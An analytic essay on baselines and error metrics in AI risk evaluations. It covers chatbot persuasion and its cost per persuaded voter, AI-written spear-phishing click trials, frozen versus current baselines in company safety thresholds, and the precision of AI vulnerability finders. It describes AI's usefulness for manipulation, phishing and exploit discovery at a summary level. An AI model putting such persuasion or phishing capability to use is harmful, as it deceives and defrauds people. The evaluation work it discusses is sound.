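In paid surveys, a conversation with a recent chatbot changes more minds than a campaign advertisement. But most people ignore invitations to talk politics with a chatbot, and nobody has shown that chatbots persuade more people per dollar or per person reached. In one small trial, AI-written phishing emails drew about as many clicks as an expert's email and far more than a generic one.

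The usual alternative to a chatbot is mass outreach, rather than a debating champion. Campaigns send leaflets and texts, buy advertisements and knock on doors, while fraudsters send one template to thousands of people. These methods reach many people but persuade few of them. Suppose a chatbot persuades 5 of every 100 people who talk to it, and a leaflet persuades 1 of every 1,000 who receive it. If only 1 in 100 people invited to talk to the chatbot does so, it persuades 1 in 2,000 of those invited, half the leaflet's rate.

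The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that some content reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one, so reach usually matters more.

### Written messages

The closest test of AI against a professionally written leaflet is *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), an experiment with 4,955 participants on divisive American political issues. GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as those of human persuasion experts, and more persuasive on some issues. Telling GPT-4 to write as a supporter of a political party made no significant difference. AI's speed gives it no advantage in a written message, since readers don't see how long the message took to write. This fits the later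 finding that AI only tied with coached debaters when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested how much more persuasive a conversation with an AI model is than a written message. Their three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, including two groups who only read a 200-word message written by an AI model.

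| Model | Opinion change from message | Extra change from conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 points | 2.94 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 points | 3.60 points |

The paper describes these gains as 41% and 52%, though the figures in the first row imply 48%. Either way, the message alone achieved about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read 200 words in about one minute. A campaign that can hold someone's attention for only a minute may therefore do better with the message.

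AI wrote the messages too, so this comparison shows the value of conversation rather than of AI. A non-AI baseline would need a message written by a human expert.

### How little ordinary campaigns change votes

Field experiments suggest that ordinary campaigning is a very weak baseline in some elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments with nine of their own on door-to-door canvassing. Their best estimate was that mail, phone calls and canvassing have zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. Their best guess for online and television advertising was also zero, but with less evidence. They argue that by election day most voters have already heard the arguments and follow their party.

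They found exceptions. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where party labels don't guide the choice. Contact long before a general election also worked at first, but the effect faded before election day. Some campaigns ran early experiments to identify persuadable voters. In one state, targeting those voters produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition, according to a summary from the Scholars Strategy Network (2017). A canvasser's effect can therefore be zero or substantial, depending on the election and which voters the campaign contacts.

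These zeros are not directly comparable with results for chatbots. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Those people had agreed to take part in a study, whereas Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero is for real voters on election day. A canvasser might also move people several points in a survey.

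In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. The removal had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or political knowledge among 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. However, only 26% of the presidential advertisements that Facebook users normally saw were meant to persuade. A larger share asked for donations, and campaigns showed most of the advertisements to their own supporters.

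An effect too small to detect may still be worth paying for. A Cato Institute brief on the same study puts the upper limit for social media advertising at 30 net votes per $1,000, or at least $33 per vote. It cites earlier research that found 6 votes per $1,000 for television advertising, or about $167 per vote.

### Cost per persuaded voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the same kind of cost for chatbots by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the chance of persuading that person.

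Chen and colleagues took the chance of persuading someone from a survey experiment on whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. A conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 points remained five weeks later. They used the full 5 points for the chatbot but only 1% of that, 0.05 points, for the video, because people in the survey had to watch it and real viewers pay less attention.

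To find out what a conversation costs, the researchers advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms, first without paying users and then offering them $1. They also priced conversations on Prolific, a paid survey website.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
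| Chatbot, Prolific users | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The arithmetic is correct. In the first row, $199.74 of advertising produced 55 conversations, or $3.63 each, and computing added about five cents per conversation, for a total of $3.68. Dividing that by 0.05 gives about $74. For the video, dividing $0.05 by 0.0005 gives $100.

But the chatbot's lead depends on the assumptions. The 1% was the lowest answer from 12 experts. Their median answer was 14%, at which the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The price of $50 per thousand views came from campaign professionals, while the price in Google's data was $2.70 to $8.10. At Google's prices, the video would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even with the 1% assumption. At $50, the video becomes cheaper than every chatbot option once it keeps just over 2% of its survey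 effect.

This calculation uses the chatbot's full survey effect. If only half of that effect remained, the cost per persuaded voter would double to between $96 and $148. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the effect, because people on Prolific seemed more willing to engage with the chatbot than people on Meta. But Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that even 1% could be too high for advertisements about candidates. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who changed their mind about college fees, but not necessarily their vote.

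The figures therefore don't establish which method is cheaper, but the calculation shows what an evaluator would have to measure, above all the effects outside a survey.

It also shows how much exposure matters. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If 5% of those 73 changed their minds, the chatbot would persuade about 4.4 of every 10,000 people who saw the advertisement. The video would persuade 5 of every 10,000 viewers even if its effect were cut to 1% of its original size.

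Reaching 130 million American adults on Meta would persuade an estimated 57,000 of them. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000. Prolific, the cheapest source of conversations, had only about 110,000 American users, so conversations there could persuade only 5,500 voters.

Someone who already controlled a popular chatbot would mostly avoid this obstacle. The leading chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025. Without recruitment costs, five cents of computing per person and a 5-point effect would bring the cost down to $1 per persuaded voter. That is probably too low, since many people who open a chatbot for help with work would not want a political conversation. But it suggests that an attacker who already has an audience could beat an ordinary campaign much more easily than one who has to find people.

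Newer models are also more persuasive in conversation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that four models from 2025 raised support on the immigration question by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. In the 2025 study, chatbots and advertisements of that length had been about equally persuasive. The newer models also had a larger effect on views about the minimum wage, 13.6 points compared with 5.9 for the advertisement. However, the researchers adjusted the 5.9 figure from a result in the earlier study because the advertisement had failed to display in theirs.

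If the newer models' advantage on immigration lasted, a conversation would be 1.5 times as effective and the chatbot's cost would fall to between $32 and $49 per persuaded voter. Chen, Kalla and Le measured opinions only immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether it lasts. The possible saving is also small compared with the uncertainty about the video's cost, which differs fourteenfold depending on whether the lowest or the median expert estimate is used.

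### Percentiles of forum users

Some evaluators compare AI with users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 4 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta".

For its *o3-mini system card*, OpenAI collected posts and human replies from the forum and had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators rated how persuasive each reply was from 1 to 5, giving 3,000 ratings in total. OpenAI reported that its models were in the 80th to 90th percentile of humans, meaning that a random AI reply had roughly an 80–90% chance of being rated higher than a random human one. This was part of the evidence for rating o3-mini a "medium" persuasion risk.

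The percentile compares a model's replies with individual human replies, including careless ones, so a model could beat 90% of them without being better than any skilled persuader. The human writers were unpaid and had no deadline or reason to please OpenAI's evaluators. The baseline is also unclear, because OpenAI says it collected "persuasive" human replies but defines the percentile by a random one.

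A more serious problem is that the evaluators were not the people the replies were meant to persuade. Chen and colleagues criticised OpenAI's earlier use of such ratings because how persuasive a message seems is rarely correlated with how much it changes opinions. An evaluator could give a fluent reply a 5 even if it didn't change the original poster's mind.

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided that problem by posting AI replies on the forum itself and counting deltas. Their experiment became controversial because the forum's users didn't know they were taking part. *Can AI Change Your View?* summarizes the results from November 2024 to March 2025.

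| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, with the poster's personal characteristics as guessed by another model | 18% |
| AI, with only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on replies that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The summary places the most successful AI version in the 99th percentile of active users and the 98th percentile of "experts" (active users who had already earned at least 30 deltas). A delta is better evidence than a stranger's rating because it comes from the person the reply was addressed to. But the researchers randomly assigned posts only among the three AI versions, not between AI and people. Human users chose which posts to answer, while the AI skipped any post that required knowledge of recent events. If the remaining posts were easier to argue with, the comparison would overstate how persuasive the AI was.

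The AI also drafted 16 replies to each post, and another model picked the best. Few forum users do anything similar, so the result partly reflects selection among drafts. A manipulator could do the same, so the test isn't unrealistic, but the percentile is a poor measure of how well the model argues compared with a person who tries equally hard.

The researchers also discarded more than half the posts because users later deleted them, leaving 478 of 1,061. Even if none of the discarded posts had produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would have been roughly 6% or 7%, still about twice the human rate. The AI probably outperformed the average comment, but to find out whether it outperformed the forum's best writers, researchers would have to assign posts at random to the AI or to those writers, with the users' consent.

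### Phishing emails

Phishing trials can measure clicks, which are closer to real harm than ratings are. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 101 volunteers into four groups. The volunteers had signed up for a study but expected marketing emails.

| Type of email | Share who clicked the link |
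|---|---|
| Generic | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The gap between AI and the generic email is unlikely to be due to chance. The tie between AI and the experts is much less certain. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is around 28 percentage points, so either could be considerably better.

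Everyone in the expert group received the same email, which suited students and researchers in general, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. The trial therefore doesn't show how the AI compares with an expert who writes to one person at a time. But the experts' single email did as well as the AI's individual ones, so personal detail may have added little for this fairly uniform audience.

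Click rates for generic emails also vary widely. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of simulated phishing, describes a field experiment in which 7,225 students received several kinds of email. The average click rate was 13.3%, close to Heiding and colleagues' 12%, but one template reached 37.3%. The AI's 54% is 4.5 times the 12% baseline but would be only about 1.4 times a baseline set by that template. Fraudsters can try many templates and keep the best one, so a fair trial would include several that have succeeded in the past.

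*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that people rated AI-written emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails from an archive. But the study relied on ratings, and people asked to judge an email may be more alert than people reading their own inbox.

Exposure matters for scams too. Heiding and colleagues had to edit their generic email because many mail programs blocked the original spam. Their 12% click rate therefore applies to emails that get through, and ordinary spam would have a lower rate per email sent. To compare AI with fraudsters' current templates, a trial would also have to report how many emails of each type reached an inbox.

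## Should the baseline change as AI enters ordinary tools?

Baselines without AI are becoming unrealistic. Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, language models write some of the harnesses that fuzzers need, and anyone can download capable models for free. Excluding all of this would restrict the comparison group to tools that few attackers would limit themselves to, but including it means that evaluators are partly comparing the new model with other AI.

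An evaluation could use any of three baselines. A frozen baseline is what people or tools could achieve at a fixed date before capable AI, such as 2021. It shows how much AI as a whole has changed what an attacker can do. A current baseline is what people achieve with today's ordinary tools, including AI search answers and free models. It shows what one more model would add. A previous-model baseline is either the developer's last model, which shows how fast models are improving, or a rival's, which shows how far ahead one company is.

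The same result can look very different depending on the baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's trial of plans for acquiring a biological weapon, the uplift was 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. With Sonnet 4 as the baseline, the uplift from Opus 4 would be only about 1.5 times (2.53 divided by 1.70).

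### Five small steps

Suppose 40 of 1,000 novices can complete a harmful task with the tools of 2021. A company then releases five models, each 1.2 times as helpful as the last, and free tools stay two releases behind.

| Release | Successes per 1,000 | Ratio to 2021 tools | Ratio to current free tools | Ratio to previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 58 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.20 |
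| 3 | 69 | 1.73 | 1.44 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 83 | 2.07 | 1.44 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 100 | 2.49 | 1.44 | 1.20 |

After five releases, each raising the success rate by 20%, the rate is about 2.5 times the original (1.2^5 ≈ 2.49). If the company had promised stronger safeguards once a model doubled the success rate, it would act at the fourth release when measuring from 2021, but never when measuring from current tools or its previous model.

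Small steps are also very hard to detect. With 90% power and a one-sided test like the one in the 2025 laboratory trial, an evaluator would need about 11,000 people in each group to detect the rise from 40 to 48 successes per 1,000, but only about 310 in each to detect the rise from 40 to 100. Multiplying the results of five smaller trials would give too imprecise an estimate. If each trial measured its ratio to within a factor of 1.5 either way, and their errors were independent, the product would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.5, as large as the whole rise from 40 to 100.

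Real models don't improve this evenly. A previous-model baseline catches sudden jumps, such as the rise from 2 to 181 Firefox exploits, and automated tests make it easy to use, but it is a poor way to notice gradual change.

### What withholding one model achieves

A frozen baseline can also overstate how much harm withholding a model would prevent. Compared with the 2021 baseline, the fifth model in the example adds 60 successes per 1,000. But if the company withheld it, attackers would still succeed 69 times per 1,000 with the free tools. Withholding the model would therefore prevent 31 successes, about half of the 60 measured from the frozen baseline. If a rival had already released an equally helpful model that attackers could use freely, withholding this one would prevent none.

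That is a good reason not to base a release decision on a frozen baseline alone. But if five companies had equally helpful models, each could truthfully say that withholding its own would change nothing, even though together they had raised successes from 40 to 100. Withholding a model can also give defenders more time if the rival's release is still months away.

A rival's model belongs in the current baseline only to the extent that attackers can use it. Evaluators should therefore test it with its safeguards on and let testers try to get around them. An open model stays in the baseline permanently once people have downloaded its weights, because nobody can recall them.

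### The baselines in company thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) uses a 2021 baseline for biological and chemical uplift. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI also requires the harms it tracks to be "net new", meaning that people could not cause them at the same scale or cost with existing tools and without frontier AI. It gives 2021 as an example when explaining this requirement.

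OpenAI doesn't explain the choice of year, but 2021 was the last full year before ChatGPT came out. Although the date sets the baseline, the threshold doesn't specify how many novices would have to succeed, so it doesn't define how much help is too much.

Other parts of the framework use different baselines. For AI research, a model reaches the High level if its help is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. For hacking, a model reaches that level by removing "existing bottlenecks" to larger operations, but the framework doesn't give a date for "existing". If criminals already automate their attacks with free models, someone could argue that a new model removes no existing bottleneck. Persuasion has no threshold because OpenAI dropped it from the framework in the same revision.

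When OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. It may accept weaker safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions make the clause more restrictive than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

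It makes sense to measure danger from a frozen baseline and take rivals' models into account when choosing safeguards. The weakness is that OpenAI would judge the increase in overall risk separately for each change, so several changes that each look harmless could still add up, as in the example of the five releases. Staying more protective than the rival limits the total only if the rival has reasonable safeguards.

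OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet Californian and European law, also has conflicting baselines. Its middle tier for biological and chemical risk keeps the 2021 baseline. Its lowest tier includes models that offer "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", but gives no date for that comparison. As AI answers improve search engines, the same model could fit both tiers, because it adds little to today's search but a lot to the tools of 2021.

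Other companies' thresholds also use different baselines. Amazon's refers to public tools, which is in effect a current baseline because it rises whenever somebody releases a better free model. Google DeepMind's comparison with competitors is a previous-model baseline. Anthropic's higher biological threshold refers to a world-leading expert, a steadier reference than a search engine, although experts now use AI too. Its hacking threshold has no stated baseline.

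*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many thresholds refer to increasing human capabilities or automating expert work without specifying whether the humans in the comparison have AI. OpenAI has also, according to the paper, used "uplift" to mean improvements between model versions rather than changes in what people achieve, so a reader could easily mistake one for the other.

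A company can avoid the problem of a changing baseline by setting a threshold that doesn't depend on one. OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking includes any model that can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for many well-protected systems without human intervention. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach this level. Such a threshold stays the same as free tools improve, but reaching it doesn't show how much Astra adds to what attackers could already do.

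These thresholds may soon change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI considers its Preparedness Framework a poor fit for the systems it is now building.

### A fuzzer with a language model attached

A software baseline is fairly easy to keep fixed. An evaluator can install a fuzzer released in 2021, use harnesses that people wrote, and repeat the same test years later. A baseline that reflects current tools would instead combine a fuzzer with a freely available language model that writes harnesses and seeds.

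Fleischer and colleagues' test on Java flaws suggests how much the choice of baseline matters. They tested Gondar, which adds AI agents to the fuzzer Jazzer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gondar triggered 33 more flaws than Jazzer did alone, but only 6 more than Gondar did with GLM-5, a model with downloadable weights.

Gondar's advance information about the flaws somewhat inflates the 33 but not the 6, since both versions had it. But Gondar was a research system, and most attackers had nothing like it. A current baseline should include only tools that attackers can realistically obtain and operate.

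A fuzzer from 2021 is a fair baseline if the evaluator reports its date and uses it only to measure change since then. If the evaluator presents it as the best available, a fuzzing researcher may fairly criticize it as the kind of weak baseline that made FuzzJIT seem better than it was.

Evaluators also need to keep the AI-assisted fuzzer at one version, because a company can change a model on its own servers without telling anyone. A downloaded model stays the same, so evaluators could keep one open model as a reference for several rounds of testing and add newer ones beside it.

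### What researchers who run uplift trials report

A trial can't give its human participants the internet of 2021, because people and AI models have added a great deal to it since then. The 2025 laboratory trial kept its control group from using AI tools but left the rest of the web available, so it only approximated OpenAI's baseline.

In July and August 2025, Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials (*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026). The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them on biology. The control groups varied widely. Some had only basic internet search or non-AI tools, and others had human experts or alternative software.

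Interviewees said that a language model adds to the many tools people already use rather than replacing a single one. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and that people stop calling some tools AI once they become familiar. On this view, there is no natural baseline without technology, so researchers have to choose a baseline and state it.

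The participants change as well. An interviewee from an AI company expected someone who had never used generative AI to gain little from it, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Another warned that a study repeated six months later would give different results because people would be more familiar with the models. Uplift could therefore rise between two trials of the same model. The group tested without AI may also change, but it is hard to predict how, because its members may have learned useful things from AI before the trial or become worse at searching without it.

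A third interviewee complained that two questions are often confused: how well people use AI now, and how well they will use a model a few years after its release. A frozen baseline doesn't clear up the confusion, because it fixes only the tools available to the group without AI. A company deciding whether to release open weights needs to know how well people will use the model later, and could estimate this better by training some participants intensively.

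Paskov and colleagues warn that an outdated baseline can produce comparisons that no longer match real conditions, while a moving one can hide large changes in absolute capability, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. The interviewees' suggestions included describing the technology that AI displaces, agreeing on standard sets of tools for common settings, and matching the baseline to the decision it will inform.

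The interviews are good evidence of what researchers find difficult, but they don't show how large these shifts are. Most interviewees worked in the United States, and only one worked for an AI company.

### The case for reporting both

The main reason to report both a frozen and a current baseline is that they inform different decisions. If a model adds a lot to what people can do with the tools of 2021 but little to what they can do with current ones, withholding it would achieve little, but governments and defenders still have to prepare for more capable attackers. If it adds a lot to current tools, the decision to release it matters. A model that added a lot to current tools but little to those of 2021 would be surprising, because it would mean that people now do worse with ordinary tools than they used to. Misleading AI answers in those tools could cause this, and an evaluator with only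 one baseline would not notice.

The main objection to adding a comparison is that it takes more resources. In hacking it mostly needs computer time, but in a laboratory it needs people. If the 2025 trial had divided its 153 participants into three equal groups instead of two, the confidence interval for each comparison would have been roughly 22% wider, and the trial was already too small. Adding a third group of the original size would have taken about 76 more people. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants in total.

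Laboratory researchers could instead run an occasional large trial with three groups, one without AI, one with free models and one with the newest model. Between trials, automated tests could track how quickly the free models improve. Reusing an old control group's results would be cheaper still, but the changes in users that the interviewees described make this risky.

With two baselines, a company can also choose which figure to quote. In the example, it could describe the fifth model as 2.5 times as helpful as older tools when promoting it, and 1.44 times as helpful as free ones when defending its release. To prevent this, the company should state in advance which baseline applies to which decision. A frozen baseline suits a capability threshold, because the threshold then stays fixed as other models improve. The narrower question of what releasing or withholding one model would change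 is better suited to a current baseline.

Even a frozen baseline may eventually need replacing, because it will become harder to find participants who are used to working without AI. Evaluators could then freeze the baseline at a later date, but they should run both the old and new baselines once so that earlier results remain comparable with later ones.

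## Which error rates and costs should a report give?

A report on a hacking model should give its precision on a random sample of everything it flagged, its recall on known flaws, and the full cost of each confirmed finding, including the time people spend checking. Anthropic has published some of these figures for Mythos Preview and its other Claude models. By November 2026, outside firms had reviewed one-sixth of the findings and confirmed 94.2% of those.

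### How a 1% error rate can mean mostly false alarms

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 20 are vulnerable. A model with 90% recall flags 18 of the 20. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,980 sound functions. Only 18 of the roughly 118 flagged functions are vulnerable, a precision of about 15%. Someone who knew only the 1% figure might expect nearly every flagged function to be vulnerable.

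The general formula is:

precision = (recall × share vulnerable) / (recall × share vulnerable + false positive rate × share sound)

The share of vulnerable functions, called the base rate, matters as much as the model's skill. In this table, the model always has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

| Vulnerable functions per 10,000 | Real findings | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
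| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 200 | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 20 | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 2% |

The first row resembles the benchmark Tang and colleagues used, in which half the cases are vulnerable. Precision also falls as developers fix bugs, even though the model hasn't changed. To reach 90% precision with 20 vulnerable functions, the model could raise only two false alarms, a false positive rate of about 0.02%.

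Repeated runs make the problem worse. If each run wrongly flagged a random 1% of the sound functions, ten runs would flag about 950 different ones, but there would still be at most 20 real findings. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so false alarms would accumulate more slowly than this, but a count of findings still means little without the number of runs.

### Why precision is easier to measure

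Khlaaf asked Anthropic for false-positive rates. Strictly defined, a false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that are wrongly flagged. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a whole codebase, because some code that looks harmless contains undiscovered flaws, so the number of harmless cases is unknown. There is also no natural unit to count. A hundred false alarms are 1% of 10,000 functions but 0.02% of 500,000 lines, so a company could make its rate look tiny by counting lines.

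An evaluator who counts functions can use the total as a fair approximation of the number of harmless ones, since flaws are rare. But the evaluator would still have to check how many of the reports are false. Measuring precision takes the same checking but doesn't require a count of harmless functions.

Reviewers don't have to check every report to estimate precision. If they check a random 200 out of 20,000 and find that 150 are real, the estimated precision is 75%, give or take about six percentage points. That margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of reports. The sample has to be random because reviewers who start with the most promising reports will get a higher figure.

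Measuring recall requires a set of known flaws. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) shows how precision alone can mislead. The company, which makes the static analyser of the same name, tested models on flaws that let one user open another user's data by changing an identifier, such as an invoice number. Human reviewers had confirmed 144 such flaws in four codebases.

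| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 80.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.9% | 6.7% |

Mythos found 20 of the 144 flaws. DeepSeek's model had the highest share of correct reports, but it missed more than 90% of the flaws.

The test is weak evidence about how Mythos ranks. Semgrep sells a competing product, and it scored Mythos by a different method from the one it used for the other models. It was also able to run Mythos only inside Anthropic's Claude Security software, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once. The surrounding software matters a great deal, since another model's recall (GPT-5.6 Sol's) varied 6.5-fold across three set-ups.

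### What Anthropic has published about Mythos Preview

Anthropic's first figure, reported by Carlini and colleagues in April, measured how often professional contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings. The contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports. Their rating matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and was within one level of it in 98%.

The 89% measures agreement about how serious a flaw is, not precision, which is the share of reported flaws that are real. Anthropic had also sorted the findings and sent the contractors only the most severe ones, so the raw output could have contained many more false alarms.

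Schneier and Lie made this objection on Schneier on Security ten days later. They called the published examples a "highlight reel" and argued that nobody could tell whether the examples were representative without knowing the false-alarm rate of the unfiltered output. If a model produces thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them, so it is less of a breakthrough than a model that is almost always right.

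Anthropic has since published regular counts. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports the May counts, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the number of reviews by August. The November figures are on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The later counts combine Mythos Preview with other Claude models.

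| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Reviewed | Confirmed | Share confirmed | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,900 | 1,726 | 90.8% | 21,119 |
| 26 August | 26,153 | 5,008 | 4,576 | 91.4% | 21,145 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 6,376 | 6,009 | 94.2% | 31,590 |

These figures partly answer the objection. Precision was above 90% on thousands of findings, far higher than any of the static analysers achieved on real code, which makes it unlikely that the model mostly invents flaws.

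The reviewed findings are probably not a random sample, though, because Anthropic gives priority to findings of critical and high severity. Echo, a software security company, warns that the 90.8% may describe only the best candidates, according to Help Net Security. If half of the 31,590 unreviewed findings were real, the precision across all findings would be about 57%. Reviewers could measure this precision, rather than guess it, by checking a random sample of a few hundred findings.

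In May, Anthropic made a projection that also assumes unchecked findings are as good as checked ones. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 findings as high or critical, and reviewers had confirmed both the flaw and the high rating in 62.4% of those they checked. Anthropic multiplied the two numbers and concluded that the model was on track to have found nearly 3,900 such flaws.

The rise to 94.2% is also puzzling. Between August and November, the number of reviewed findings grew by 1,368, but the number of confirmed ones grew by 1,433. Even if every newly reviewed finding had been confirmed, the share would have reached only 93.2%. Anthropic must therefore have changed some earlier verdicts or stopped counting some rejected findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company cut three other totals after finding duplicates and withdrawing some findings, but it does not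 mention this change. The correction may well be legitimate, but the increase alone doesn't show that the models became more accurate.

### Who decides that a finding is real?

Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive when an outside security firm confirms it. These true positives include duplicates and flaws that the software's maintainers will not fix, for example because the faulty code is hard to reach. Anthropic describes the number of patches as a more reliable but slower measure of impact. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings reported to them.

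The security company VulnCheck doubts the 94.2%. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report lists 1,654 entries as duplicates, 419 as withdrawn and only 217 as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article, checked the criticism against Anthropic's data and found that only part of it held up.

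VulnCheck's comparison of 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is unfair, because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Anthropic defines a duplicate as an entry for the same bug as another of its own findings, whereas VulnCheck took the duplicates as a sign that other people had found the flaws first.

Duplicates make up more than a fifth of the 7,349 entries in the ledger, so the number of separate flaws is well below the number of findings. Fuzzing researchers found a similar gap when they traced thousands of crashes to a handful of bugs.

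VulnCheck's best evidence comes from curl. In October, Anthropic started a free scanning service for open-source projects, which VulnCheck says shifts the work of checking reports to maintainers. Curl's maintainers had published 34 of the service's reports. They had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet judged the other nine, so 24% of the 25 judged reports were vulnerabilities.

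That is far from 94.2%, but the two figures measure different things. Some of the 19 may be ordinary bugs, and maintainers apply a stricter standard than an outside firm because they know what their software is meant to guarantee. People and AI tools had also already found hundreds of bugs in curl, and precision falls when few real flaws are left. Readers need both figures, and for each they need to know who judged the findings and whether anyone had filtered them first.

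Schneier complained again in June, writing in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that there was "something fishy about the data", that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. Anthropic had good reasons for some of this, since maintainers need time to write patches and publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. But overall error rates don't reveal any particular flaw, so the need for secrecy doesn't justify leaving them out.

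### What a crash oracle cannot confirm

According to Carlini and colleagues, a crash oracle such as AddressSanitizer removes nearly all false alarms for memory errors. The older model Opus 4.6 sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs, and all of them were real. With no errors in 112 reports, the true error rate could still be up to about 3%, which is low.

Carlini and colleagues concede that their near-perfect check for memory errors can't confirm logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in someone without a password. A report that pools the two kinds of error can therefore hide a much lower precision for logic flaws, so it should give the precision for each separately.

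An oracle can also reject real flaws. In an analysis of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe a bug that crashed the program only on the second attempt, so systems that tested each input once discarded valid evidence. Another bug needed a detector other than AddressSanitizer, and only one of the seven teams handled it correctly. Reports should therefore name the oracle and say how many times the evaluator ran each input.

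Nor does a crash establish severity. The FFmpeg flaw was real, but Anthropic didn't consider it critical. Several later counts suggest that Claude rates its findings too highly:

- Reviewers confirmed 1,587 of the findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical by May, but gave 493 of them a rating below high.
- Of eight findings that it rated critical and that later received a CVE number, Help Net Security reports that only one kept the rating.
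- For findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two levels and the maintainers put 51.3% there, as Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, calculated from the ledger.

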